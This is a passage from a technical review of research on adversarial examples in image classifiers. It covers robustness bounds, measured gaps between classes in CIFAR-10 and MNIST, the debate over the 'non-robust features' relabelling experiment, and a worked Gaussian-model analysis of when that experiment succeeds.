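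The inputs must also be spread out in the right way, which depends on the norm. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the classical theorem from ℓ2 to other norms, including ℓ∞. For a single cloud with σ = 5, the result implies that a region with 1% probability may grow to only 1.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. This happens when the mistakes depend on only one coordinate, because the adversary can change that coordinate by only a tenth of its standard deviation. Concentration therefore doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable in the worked case. The one-example classifier is fragile because its mistakes depend a little on all 10,000 coordinates, and the adversary can change them all at once.

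A theorem by Shafahi and co-authors does without the assumption of ordinary errors and instead limits how densely a class may be packed. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, restate it for points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. For at least one class, the share of inputs that an adversary can attack successfully is no less than

1 − αβ · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

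where α is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere on the sphere and β is a constant that depends on n. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about one part in 4.7 million. If αβ is moderate, nearly every input of the class is vulnerable. But if αβ is more than about 4.7 million, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

Pal and colleagues construct a case of this kind. One class lies entirely within a distance of 0.1 of some point P on the sphere and becomes ever denser towards P, while the other class spreads evenly over the rest. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound gives no information. A robust classifier is also easy to find. It assigns everything within 0.2 of P to the first class and everything else to the second. An adversary who can move inputs by up to 0.1 cannot push any input of the first class across the border. The adversary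 can move inputs of the second class across it if they lie within 0.3 of P, but in 3,072 dimensions practically none do.

Pal and colleagues also prove that some packing of this kind is necessary. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget ε, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing an outer layer only 0.01 thick leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume. Robustly classifiable data must occupy what remains. (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", although data with concentration of measure are, if anything, spread out.)

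Packing alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small set and hardly any of its inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. This is the gap condition with a few exceptions allowed. They take the existence of partly robust classifiers, including human vision, as a sign that natural images are packed in this way. That is plausible, since random pixels almost never look like a photograph, but it doesn't show how far apart the classes are.

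### How far apart are the classes in real collections?

Yang and colleagues measured the distances directly. For four image collections, they searched for the closest pair of differently labelled pictures, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm:

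| Collection | Usual budget ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Closest pair, training set | Closest pair, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The pictures in all four collections are far enough apart, by a factor of 1.5 to 18. Yang and colleagues calculated these figures after removing a few pictures from two of the collections. They removed three of the 73,257 pictures in SVHN, because one appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the collections, to show that a network can represent such a classifier.

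The optimal-transport formula gives the same answer. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training pictures each of cats and horses from CIFAR-10, marked every cat-horse pair within 2ε, and computed the largest number of those pairs that share no picture. In the ℓ∞ norm, the least possible error was zero for ε up to about 0.2, or 51/255. Pydi and Jog found that it was still zero at 40/255 for cats and dogs.

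With ℓ2 budgets, Bhagoji and colleagues could also compare the formula with actual training. According to the formula, the budget at which no classifier can beat chance is much larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, so by this measure CIFAR-10's classes are the furthest apart. But adversarial training failed first on CIFAR-10, at budgets above 1.5, compared with 3.8 for MNIST and 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST. Distances between sampled pictures evidently do not determine how hard robust training is.

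All these measurements concern the pictures in a collection, whereas the question is about the distribution they come from. The difference can be very large, and the Gaussian model is an example. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the worked case, the noise makes any two of them differ greatly in at least one of the 10,000 coordinates, so the closest pair from opposite classes will be about 22 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. By the gap condition, the sample seems to allow perfect robustness up to a budget of 11, yet no classifier does better than chance on the distribution at a budget of 1.

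The sample is misleading because the adversary only has to reach a place where inputs from both classes are equally likely, not any particular input of the other class. In high dimensions, a sample leaves nearly all such places empty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that pictures from different classes may come close to each other, but too rarely to appear in test sets. The Gaussian example shows that the distances alone do not establish this. They would if photographs varied in far fewer ways than they have pixels, because a sample of 50,000 could then represent the distribution much better.

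Pydi and Jog tried to fill in the empty space by replacing each picture with a bell-shaped distribution centred on it, as if the collection contained endless noisy copies of the picture. They then computed a lower limit on the error of any classifier on these distributions. For cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the lowest possible error was zero for the pictures themselves. With the widest distributions, whose width was half the average distance between pictures of the two classes, every classifier had an error of at least 25%. The answer therefore depends on how widely one assumes each picture's probability spreads, which cannot be determined from the collection. The budget of 3 is also six times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

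### Two very different limits for CIFAR-10

Two other groups estimated the best possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using models of its data distribution. One estimate is above 93% and the other is below 68%, even though the lower one is for smaller perturbations.

The higher figure comes from attempts to test whether concentration of measure affects real pictures. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) devised a general method that searches for a region that contains a given share of the pictures, such as 5%, and grows as little as possible when enlarged by ε. A classifier could make all of its mistakes inside that region and still be fairly robust. They could not check every possible region, so for ℓ∞ budgets they considered only regions left after removing a number of boxes from the space. The best such region for CIFAR-10 grew to 18.1% of the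 pictures at a budget of 8/255, which allows a robust accuracy of about 82%.

Prescott and colleagues searched among simpler regions, each lying on one side of a flat boundary. They tested the method on bell-shaped data where the exact answer is 84.13%, and it returned 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, it found a region containing 5.2% of the held-out pictures that grew to contain only 6.3% when expanded by 8/255, the usual budget. Another region grew to contain 7.3% when expanded by 16/255. A classifier that is wrong inside the first region and right everywhere else would therefore have a robust accuracy of 93.7% at 8/255.

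This is good evidence that concentration of measure does not make CIFAR-10 classifiers fragile, but weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists in the usual sense. Prescott and colleagues assume that every possible picture has one correct label, and they use the true-label convention. Applying the 93.7% to the original-label convention requires assuming that changes of 8/255 never alter the correct label, which means assuming a gap between the classes that the result does not measure. Prescott and colleagues also note that their classifier may not be learnable, because constructing it requires the correct label of every picture.

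Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the opposite assumption, that the correct label of many pictures is uncertain. A small, blurred picture that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. If the same picture can belong to either class, every classifier must sometimes be wrong about it, and the lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness raises this minimum, because a classifier must give the same label to everything within ε of an input, so uncertainty at one point affects the whole neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun spread the distribution of each class over a distance of ε and calculate how much of it ends up too close to a border between classes, or on the wrong side.

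Their formula works well when the distribution is known. For a simple artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, it gives a highest possible robust accuracy of 85.72%. A network they trained reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%, meaning that a computer had proved, for each input counted in that figure, that no permitted change could alter the label. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a limit of 67.49% at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

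The distribution of photographs is not known, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with a standard technique that places a smooth bump on every training picture and adds the bumps up. This closely resembles Pydi and Jog's method of using clouds and has the same weakness. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, which is very few for estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions, so the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. If the classes were as far apart as the pictures that Yang and colleagues measured, Zhang and Sun's formula would give a limit of 100%.

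The estimates disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about pictures that are not in the collection:

| Estimate | Budget | Assumption about unseen pictures | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | As far apart as those in the collection | 100% |
| Prescott and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Every picture has one correct label | At least 93.7%, with about 5% ordinary error |
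| Pydi and Jog, widest clouds, cats and dogs only | ℓ2, 3 | Noisy copies surround each picture | At most 75% |
| Zhang and Sun | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Smooth bumps around the pictures, with overlapping classes | At most 67.49% |

Zhang and Sun defend the overlap by pointing out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures disagreed about more than a third of them. This disagreement is real, but it cannot explain most of the gap between 67.49% and 100%. If it made many labels uncertain, it would also reduce standard accuracy, and ordinary networks label about 95% of the test pictures correctly. Zhang and Sun themselves estimate that the Bayes error without an adversary is only a few per cent. The rest of the loss comes from the blurring, and therefore from the estimated positions of the classes.

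There is also direct evidence against the lower limit of 67.49% at 2/255. The network that reached 71.07% at 8/255 in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues must do at least as well at 2/255. The two figures are compatible only if the attacks missed adversarial examples for several per cent of the test pictures, or if the test set is unusually easy. More likely, the estimated distribution has too much overlap.

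A trained network is the most reliable evidence that robust classification is possible, because it requires no assumption about unseen pictures. At 8/255, an ordinary network fails on all of every 100 test pictures. Judging by known attacks, the 71.07% robust accuracy means that the lack of any robust classifier can explain at most 29 of those failures. At 2/255 the evidence doesn't depend on attacks, since Zhang and Sun cite a network from 2023 with a certified robust accuracy of 62.84%. For most CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network is fragile even though a more robust classifier exists. For the rest, nobody has yet produced a classifier that withstands the attacks or proved that there is none.

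## What happens when adversarial inputs are used as training examples of the target class?

Ilyas and colleagues based their objection on an experiment in which networks trained on pictures whose labels look wrong to any person learned to recognize ordinary photographs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two researchers who doubted the result, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rebuilt the experiment and found the same effect. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about what the result means.

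### How the experiment works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training set.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. Under random relabelling, all classes are equally likely, including the true one. Under fixed relabelling, the target is always the next class on the list, so on CIFAR-10 every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
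3. Search for the change within the budget that makes the first network most confident in the target class. The search works as in adversarial training, but takes 100 steps of length 0.1.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch, in the ordinary way, on these altered and relabelled pictures only.
6. Test the new network on unmodified test pictures with their true labels.

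Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. On a picture 224 pixels square, a budget of 3 allows about 2/255 per number if the adversary spreads it evenly. The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals, so a person who tried to learn the classes from the new training set would learn nonsense. The networks did much better:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
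|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial pictures, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories are kinds of dog, so a program that always answers "dog" would score about 58% if the test pictures have the same proportions. But neither relabelled set would train a network to always answer "dog", because random relabelling makes all labels equally common and fixed relabelling gives the dogs the label of another class.

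The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that another group collected. They scored 55% there after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling, so their success did not depend on a peculiarity of the original test images.

### What counts as a feature?

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result in terms of features. Formally, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data distribution. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, two averages describe it:

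usefulness = average of y·f(x)

robust usefulness at ε = average of [ min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x′) ]

A feature is useful if the first average is clearly positive, because the feature's sign then tends to match the label. It is also robust if the second average is positive, because the sign still tends to match the label after the worst permitted change. A useful feature is non-robust if the second average is negative.

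In the worked case of the Gaussian model, with a budget of 0.5, the scaled inner product of the input with θ has a usefulness of almost 1 and a robust usefulness of 0.5, so the definition counts it as a robust feature. The inner product with a single training example has a usefulness of 0.97 and a robust usefulness of −1.00, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. Yet the classifier that relies on it is fragile only because it has seen too few examples. The definition therefore does not distinguish between a fragile pattern in the data and a badly estimated version of a robust one.

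Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition of non-robust features "vacuous" because every distribution has them. Given any robust feature, one can reverse its sign on inputs that never occur in the data but that an adversary can reach. The new function is non-robust, even though it agrees with the old one on all real data.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) identifies another gap in the definition of non-robust features. A function can be useful because of one part, which is robust, and fragile because of another, which is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain the experiment. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. Under fixed relabelling, the useful part would then be paired with the wrong label, and the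 new network would do badly on the test set. The evidence for non-robust features therefore comes from the experiment, and the formal definition adds little.

### Why a fixed rule is the stricter test

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains a loophole in random relabelling with a small example. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the adversary can change it by only 0.1. If we assign the target labels "cat" and "dog" at random, the feature at first averages zero under both labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in pictures with the target "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in those with the target "dog". With enough pictures, a learner will learn from this small difference to associate high values with "cat". It will then classify new cats and dogs perfectly, although no non-robust feature was involved.

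Fixed relabelling closes the loophole. If every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the feature is 0.9 in the pictures labelled "dog" and −0.9 in those labelled "cat". The learner therefore learns to associate high values with "dog" and gets every new picture wrong. A network that relies on what a person can see in the pictures should likewise have close to zero accuracy on the true labels, well below chance.

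Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the loophole matters. He took ten features from a linear classifier, checked mathematically that they were robust to ℓ2 changes of 0.25, and trained a new linear classifier on them alone. When trained on the randomly relabelled data, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features account for some of the 63.3% in the original experiment. They may account for more than Goh found, since a deep network could also use robust features that are not linear. With fixed relabelling, however, his classifier scored only 6.81%, which is worse than chance. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with the criticism of random relabelling and replied that it was one of the main reasons for including the fixed version.

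The fixed version also let Ilyas and colleagues measure which kind of feature the network relied on more. They tested the same network against the true labels and against the shifted ones, where the right answer for a cat is "deer". It scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so although both kinds of feature could predict the labels in the training set, the network relied more on the ones that people cannot see.

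The control used adversarial pictures made with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. A change of 0.5 rarely alters such a network's prediction, so the pictures should contain little information about the target class. The new network then scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible content with the wrong names. With random relabelling, the same control gave 25.2%, close to Goh's 23.5%, which suggests that most of this accuracy came through the loophole.

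### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data. Nakkiran tested whether adversarial examples can exist without such features. He searched for changes that fool one network but not a group of others trained for the same task. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for standard adversarial changes. But they made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard changes.

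He then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. The results are easiest to compare with those of Ilyas and colleagues in one table:

| How the CIFAR-10 training pictures were made | Budget | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | ℓ2, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
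| Nakkiran, usual attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, usual attack | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack | ℓ2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the adversarial pictures that did not transfer learned almost only the visible content. Although these pictures had fooled the first network, the new networks seem to have learned nothing about the target class from them.

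Nakkiran's results for the usual attack also weaken one part of the original account, because they show that networks do not always rely more on invisible patterns than on visible ones. At 8/255, his network did better on the shifted labels than on the true ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Its score of 23.7% on the true labels is still far more than visible content can explain, so the invisible patterns certainly contributed. The outcome seems to depend on the attack, the budget and the network (Nakkiran used a smaller one, ResNet-18).

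A network could also score low under fixed relabelling because it ignored information about the target class in the altered pictures and relied on the visible content, which predicted the labels more easily. Under random relabelling, the visible content no longer predicts the labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried this with non-transferring pictures in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and their network scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing. Training on the usual kind gave 62.0%, close to the original result. With fixed relabelling, the scores were 7.8% for the non-transferring pictures and 33.4% for the usual kind.

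Some adversarial perturbations carry information about the target class that holds for new pictures, while others fool a network almost as reliably and carry practically none. Nakkiran added a case of his own, using artificial black and white squares. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since the original paper had already allowed for other causes, but they claim that correcting those causes will not make networks robust as long as useful non-robust features remain.

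Ilyas and colleagues also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. They had trained five kinds of network on the same pictures with fixed relabelling. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's pictures fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and networks learn hardly anything from them.

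Nakkiran pointed out a practical consequence of the original experiment. If we rename the classes so that every altered picture has its correct label again, the trained network's answers shift with the names, and it calls a cat a bird, or a dog a deer, in 43.7% of cases. Someone who can make invisible changes to every training picture could therefore damage a classifier without changing any labels.

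### Does the new network merely copy the old one?

The first network agrees with nearly all of the wrong labels, so they are not arbitrary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the new network learns by imitating the first one's answers, a process called distillation, and that this does not require adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then took the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, left them unaltered, labeled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. Although every label was wrong, the new network scored 49.7% on the test set.

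In his second, stranger example, he trained a network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST and then had it classify pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. It gave the clothes nonsensical labels, such as "8" for a dress. But a new network trained only on the clothes with these labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the word "distillation" but argue that the new network must be acquiring the features the first network uses, not its parameters, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. For example, a half-trained network may have learned that frogs often appear on green backgrounds and so mistake a horse on grass for a frog. A new network that learns "frog" from such mistakes will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. Copying the first network's features would not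 help if they were useless on new pictures.

Wallace scattered 32 points in a square, labelled them at random, and trained a network until it got all 32 right. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, got 23 of the original 32 right. Random labels contain no pattern that would hold for new points, so the second network can only have recovered part of what the first had memorized. Copying a network this way therefore passes on accidents of the training set as well as real patterns. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the test pictures were new to both networks, so at least part of what the second network learned was general.

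Wallace's explanation fits the results from Nakkiran's pictures less well. If a new network needs only enough inputs whose labels match the first network's predictions, these pictures should work as well as any others, because 98.6% of their labels match. Yet the new network learned almost nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues also argue that a deep network is too flexible to be determined by a limited set of its outputs, and mention a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. That argument is weaker, because Wallace's network learned to recognize digits from pictures of clothes, which shows that a new network can sometimes recover a lot from unrelated inputs.

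*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) also offers a geometric explanation, which doesn't rely on features. In its example, which has two classes, cats and guacamole, all natural pictures lie on a level surface. A trained network's border between the classes stays close to this surface, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, and anything above the border counts as a cat. An attack turns a cat into "guacamole" by moving it straight down through the border. A new network trained on the lowered cats with the label "guacamole" will put its own border just above them. The original cats lie above this new border, so the new network classifies them as cats.

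According to the paper, this explanation does not necessarily contradict the one by Ilyas and colleagues. The paper does show that the direction of a small movement can be enough to teach a network which side of a border belongs to which class. But it is not obvious why Nakkiran's pictures, which also cross the first network's border, then teach so little.

Mathematicians have since proved that the experiment must succeed in some simple settings. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* covers networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs are at right angles to one another, and finds that even changes to a few pixels can contain enough information for the network to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the assumption about the inputs. It proves that, for any data distribution,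 the predictions of a sufficiently wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples match those of a network trained on clean, correctly labelled data. At least for such networks, the experiment's success is therefore not evidence of anything special about photographs.

### Do the patterns help other kinds of learning?

The networks discussed so far all learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to methods that learn from pictures without labels. One such method, contrastive learning, learns to recognize two altered versions of the same picture as related. Another fills in missing patches, and a third removes added noise. If non-robust features describe the pictures as well as ordinary features do, they should help these methods too.

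Li and colleagues used a training set from the original paper other than the relabelled one. Each example starts as a random training picture, which is changed, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network's internal representation of it resembles that of a second picture. The changed picture gets the second picture's label. Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained with labels on such a set scored 87.68% on CIFAR-10.

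Li and colleagues trained networks on these pictures with each method and added a simple linear classifier on top. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original pictures. For non-robust features on CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the methods was 0.307. For a similar training set that contains mainly robust features, made with an adversarially trained network, the lowest ratio was 0.791. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, not "real" features of the pictures.

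The low ratio may be partly due to how the training set was made. Each picture still looks like the random picture it started from, which has nothing to do with its label. Training without labels does little to make a network pick up an almost invisible change, so the network will mostly represent what the picture visibly shows. The test therefore shows that a network needs labels to pick out these patterns, not that the patterns fail to predict the labels.

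Their other results support the shortcut idea more directly. They made another set of pictures by attacking a network trained with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning on this set reached 60.02% accuracy, but ordinary training with labels reached only 18.71%. They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture is the same. So whether a perturbation carries usable information depends partly on the learning method.

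### Which kind do ordinary attacks find?

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, so it matters how common each is. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much an adversarial change affected the copies' answers. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes, and a value near 0 means the copies' answers hardly changed. They call the second kind of adversarial example a bug because it exploits a blind spot of one particular network.

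For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under a standard attack, the proportions changed quickly with the ℓ∞ budget:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominate at the smallest budget and nearly disappear at the usual budget of 8/255. But the table covers only what a standard attack finds. Nakkiran's attack used the same 8/255 budget and almost always succeeded, yet its adversarial examples didn't transfer to other networks. At that budget, an ordinary network is vulnerable both to changes that transfer and to changes that don't, and the standard attack tends to find the ones that do.

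The two kinds of adversarial picture also respond differently to further changes. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial pictures made with a budget of 16/255. Those from the standard attack kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to their true label.

Some training methods help against bugs but not against attacks on the features that the copies share. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters that still work well after small changes to them. At a budget of 1/255, it raised the network's robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among the successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to affect the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051, or about 13/255.

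This way of sorting adversarial examples assumes that whatever several networks have in common comes from the data distribution. But Crawford and colleagues' networks differed only in their random starting points, so they may also share mistakes that come from training on the same 50,000 pictures, as learners with the same small sample do in the Gaussian model. A perturbation that affects all the networks may therefore exploit a real pattern in photographs, a shared error due to too little data, or both.

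## Could the relabelling experiment succeed if data shortage were the whole story?

The one-example classifier in the Gaussian model is fragile only because it has too little data. We can therefore use the model to test the claim that adversarial inputs "cannot be utilized" as examples of the opposite class, by working through the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on paper. The calculation below is not from either of the two disputing papers. It uses the earlier worked case, with d = 10,000 coordinates, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, and noise of size σ = 5.

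Let s be the list of signs of the attacked classifier's weights. An attack towards the target t (+1 or −1) adds εts to the input, so an input of true class y becomes

x′ = yθ + εts + σg

and its new label is t. We give the new learner as many of these altered inputs as it wants, so that a second shortage of data cannot affect the result.

### Fixed relabelling

With two classes, fixed relabelling always makes the target the opposite class, so y = −t and the altered input is

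x′ = t(−θ + εs) + σg

The relabelled data again follow a Gaussian model, with −θ + εs in place of θ. A learner that multiplies each input by its new label and averages the results will learn the weights −θ + εs. These are also the best possible weights for the relabelled data, so a more sophisticated learner would learn them too.

Suppose first that the attacked classifier had unlimited data, so that s matches θ in every coordinate. The new learner's weights are then −(1 − ε)θ. When ε is below 1, they point in exactly the wrong direction, and the new classifier gets nearly every clean input wrong. When ε is above 1, they point in the right direction, and it gets nearly every clean input right. No robust classifier exists once ε reaches 1, so the switch happens exactly where Ilyas and colleagues predicted.

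In this case, however, the altered inputs are not adversarial examples for ε below 1, because the attacked classifier is robust and still labels them correctly. The one-example classifier is more relevant, since an attack with ε = 0.5 fools it almost every time. The signs of its weights come from θ plus noise five times as large, so they match the signs of θ in only Φ(1/5), or 58%, of the coordinates. Matches outnumber mismatches by 16% of the coordinates, so the attack adds only about 0.16ε of θ to each input, which already contains a full −θ. The added θ outweighs the −θ only when ε exceeds 1/0.1585, or about 6.3. At ε = 5 the new classifier still gets only 20% of clean inputs right, and at ε = 10 it gets 88%.

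With more data behind the attacked classifier, the switch moves towards 1 but never passes it:

| Examples behind the attacked classifier | Signs that match θ | Budget at which the new classifier becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 67% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.1 |
| 25 | 84% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 |

No other attack lets the new classifier beat chance either, as long as ε is below 1. The new weights are −θ plus the average change, and the classifier does better than chance only if their inner product with θ is positive. The −θ term contributes −d. The change contributes at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of θ's entries, and that sum is at most d when θ has length √d. The total is therefore at most −(1 − ε)d, which is negative. This holds even if the entries of θ differ in size, so it applies to all the budgets up to 1/4 for which Schmidt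 and colleagues proved that averaging enough examples gives a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues were therefore right about those budgets for learners that average.

The same inner product also determines whether the altered inputs would fool a classifier with θ itself as its weights, which is the classifier that unlimited data would produce. Under fixed relabelling, the new learner therefore succeeds only if the attack would also fool that classifier. The attack on the one-example classifier would not, so the new learner gains nothing useful from it.

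The Gaussian model therefore predicts close to 0% accuracy on the true labels and close to 100% on the swapped ones. Nakkiran's non-transferring pictures came fairly close to that pattern, with 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the swapped ones. The standard adversarial pictures of Ilyas and colleagues did not fit it, with 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the swapped ones.

### Random relabelling

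If a coin toss decides the target, the altered inputs with a given label come equally from the two true classes. When they are averaged, the θ from one class cancels the −θ from the other, and only εs remains. The size of ε doesn't change a linear classifier's answers, so the new classifier in effect uses s as its weights.

For an attack on the one-example classifier, the new classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is Φ(0.1585 × 100 / 5) = Φ(3.17), or 99.92%, almost matching the attacked classifier's 99.996%. The signs match θ in only 58% of the coordinates, but with 10,000 coordinates that is enough for high accuracy. Random relabelling can therefore succeed when the attacked classifier is fragile only for lack of data, even at budgets far below 1.

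The cancellation is never exact in a finite sample. With n altered inputs, it leaves a remainder of about θ/√n with a random sign. This remainder has to be small compared with the 0.079θ that the attack contributes at ε = 0.5. The two are about equal at 160 inputs, so the experiment needs many times that number. With 10,000 inputs, the new classifier's accuracy is above 99% on nearly every draw. At ε = 0.1, the same result would take 25 times as many.

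The best possible rule predicts the new labels better than averaging does. It first identifies an input's true class, which is easy because θ is still plainly visible in the input. It then subtracts that class's mean, θ or −θ, and checks whether the remainder points along s or against it. In an altered input, the remainder is noise plus εts, which reveals the target. In a clean input, the remainder is only noise, so the rule is equally likely to give either answer.

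For ε = 0.5 and an attack on the one-example classifier, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Errors on the relabelled data | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average the examples | about 2 in a trillion | 99.92% |
| Subtract the true class mean first | about 1 in 10²³ | 50% |

No realistic amount of relabelled data would show which of the two rules a learner had found, since both fit almost perfectly. But one of them classifies clean inputs very well, and the other is useless on them. Whether random relabelling "works" in the Gaussian model therefore depends on the learner and not only on the data. (If the attacked classifier had unlimited data, averaging would fit only half of the relabelled inputs at this budget, namely those whose target happened to be their true class. It would still classify clean inputs almost perfectly.)

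In their replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues argued that neither the random nor the fixed version of their experiment would have the same result if adversarial examples came only from flaws such as overfitting. In the Gaussian model, this is true of the fixed version but not the random one. Their argument holds for the classifier they used as an illustration, which puts a large weight on a feature that is useless for natural images. But the weights of a classifier trained on too little data are usually partly right, and in the Gaussian model that is enough for the random version to succeed. Goh's robust features leaked into the CIFAR-10 data in the same way.

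### What if the new learner gets no extra data?

Ilyas and colleagues altered the same 50,000 pictures that had trained the first network. If we train the first classifier in the Gaussian model on a single example and then alter that example, the new classifier still learns the wrong direction under fixed relabelling. Random relabelling gives a good classifier if the target equals the true class and a bad one otherwise, so it succeeds half the time.

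With ten examples, plain averaging already had a robust accuracy of 99.6% at ε = 0.5. But a learner trained on randomly relabelled versions of the same ten examples would average only about 76% on clean inputs, because the true classes often don't cancel out. The new learner needs about 50 examples to succeed reliably. In the worked case, a dataset large enough for random relabelling to work is therefore also large enough to train a robust classifier.

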